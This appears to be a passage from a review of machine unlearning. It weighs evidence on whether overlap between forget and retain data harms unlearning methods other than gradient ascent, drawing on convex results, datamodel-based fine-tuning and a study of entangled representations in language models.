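More recent work tries to predict how difficult unlearning will be. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) does so from signals inside the model. *Loss is Not Behavior* uses estimates of overlap to predict which retained examples unlearning will disturb most in a language model trained on TOFU. Its predictions had rank correlations between 0.26 and 0.49, about as good as predictions based on each example's loss or gradient size.

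### Is overlap a problem for unlearning or only for ascent?

A defender of the usual list could argue that overlapping data is a problem for gradient ascent and not for unlearning in general, because retraining handles it. This is right for convex models. Retraining gives the correct weight in every row of the airport table, and a Newton step is exact for ridge regression however much the two sets overlap. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues accept that their criticism doesn't apply to influence functions or certified methods.

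Results from deep networks also offer some support. Georgiev and colleagues predict what a retrained network would output, then fine-tune the original to match those outputs on forgotten and retained images. They can make these predictions by training many networks on random subsets of the data and estimating how much each training example adds to each output. On selected forget sets from CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet, the method used no ascent and came close to matching retraining with a small fraction of the computation. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues question how well it scales once all the computation is counted.

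The Newton step's advantage doesn't clearly carry over to networks. In *Loss is Not Behavior*, a Newton step on a small digit classifier missed the retrained model's outputs by 0.455 on random forget sets, compared with 0.010 for descent-ascent. This is weak evidence for ascent because ρ was typically around 0.001, which made descent-ascent almost the same as training on the retain set. The retrained model in this test also started from the original's weights, so descent-ascent and retraining were nearly identical procedures. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues warn against using this digit dataset because the original and retrained models are so similar that a method can seem to succeed by doing almost nothing.

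*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) provides the best evidence against the reply. Wybitul and colleagues trained six language models, each with 254 million weights, on the same Wikipedia articles. For part of training, articles on biology could update only a small section of the network. The longer this lasted, the more the model separated biology from other subjects. The researchers then made every model forget biology, using the same data and methods.

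| Unlearning method | Raises the forget loss directly? | Damage to other subjects in the least separated model, relative to the most separated ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted gradient ascent | Yes | About 4 times |
| RMU | No | About 4 times |
| Weight divergence regularization | No | About 1.3 times |

The comparison holds the increase in loss on biology equal. RMU scrambles the model's internal representations of biology, and weight divergence regularization trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their original values. Neither method uses gradient ascent, so overlap made unlearning more damaging even without it, though the 1.3-fold difference was within the range of error. The special training may also have changed the models in other ways, and the test measured collateral damage, not distance from a retrained model. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*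 (2026) likewise finds that retained examples closely related to the forget set are the most vulnerable, and adds a second stage of training to restore performance on them.

The reply therefore holds for the failure that Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove, but not for every effect of overlap in deep networks. It is also too broad. Retraining works equally well despite a non-convex loss, random seeds and path dependence, so the same reasoning would rule out those three as reasons unlearning is hard.
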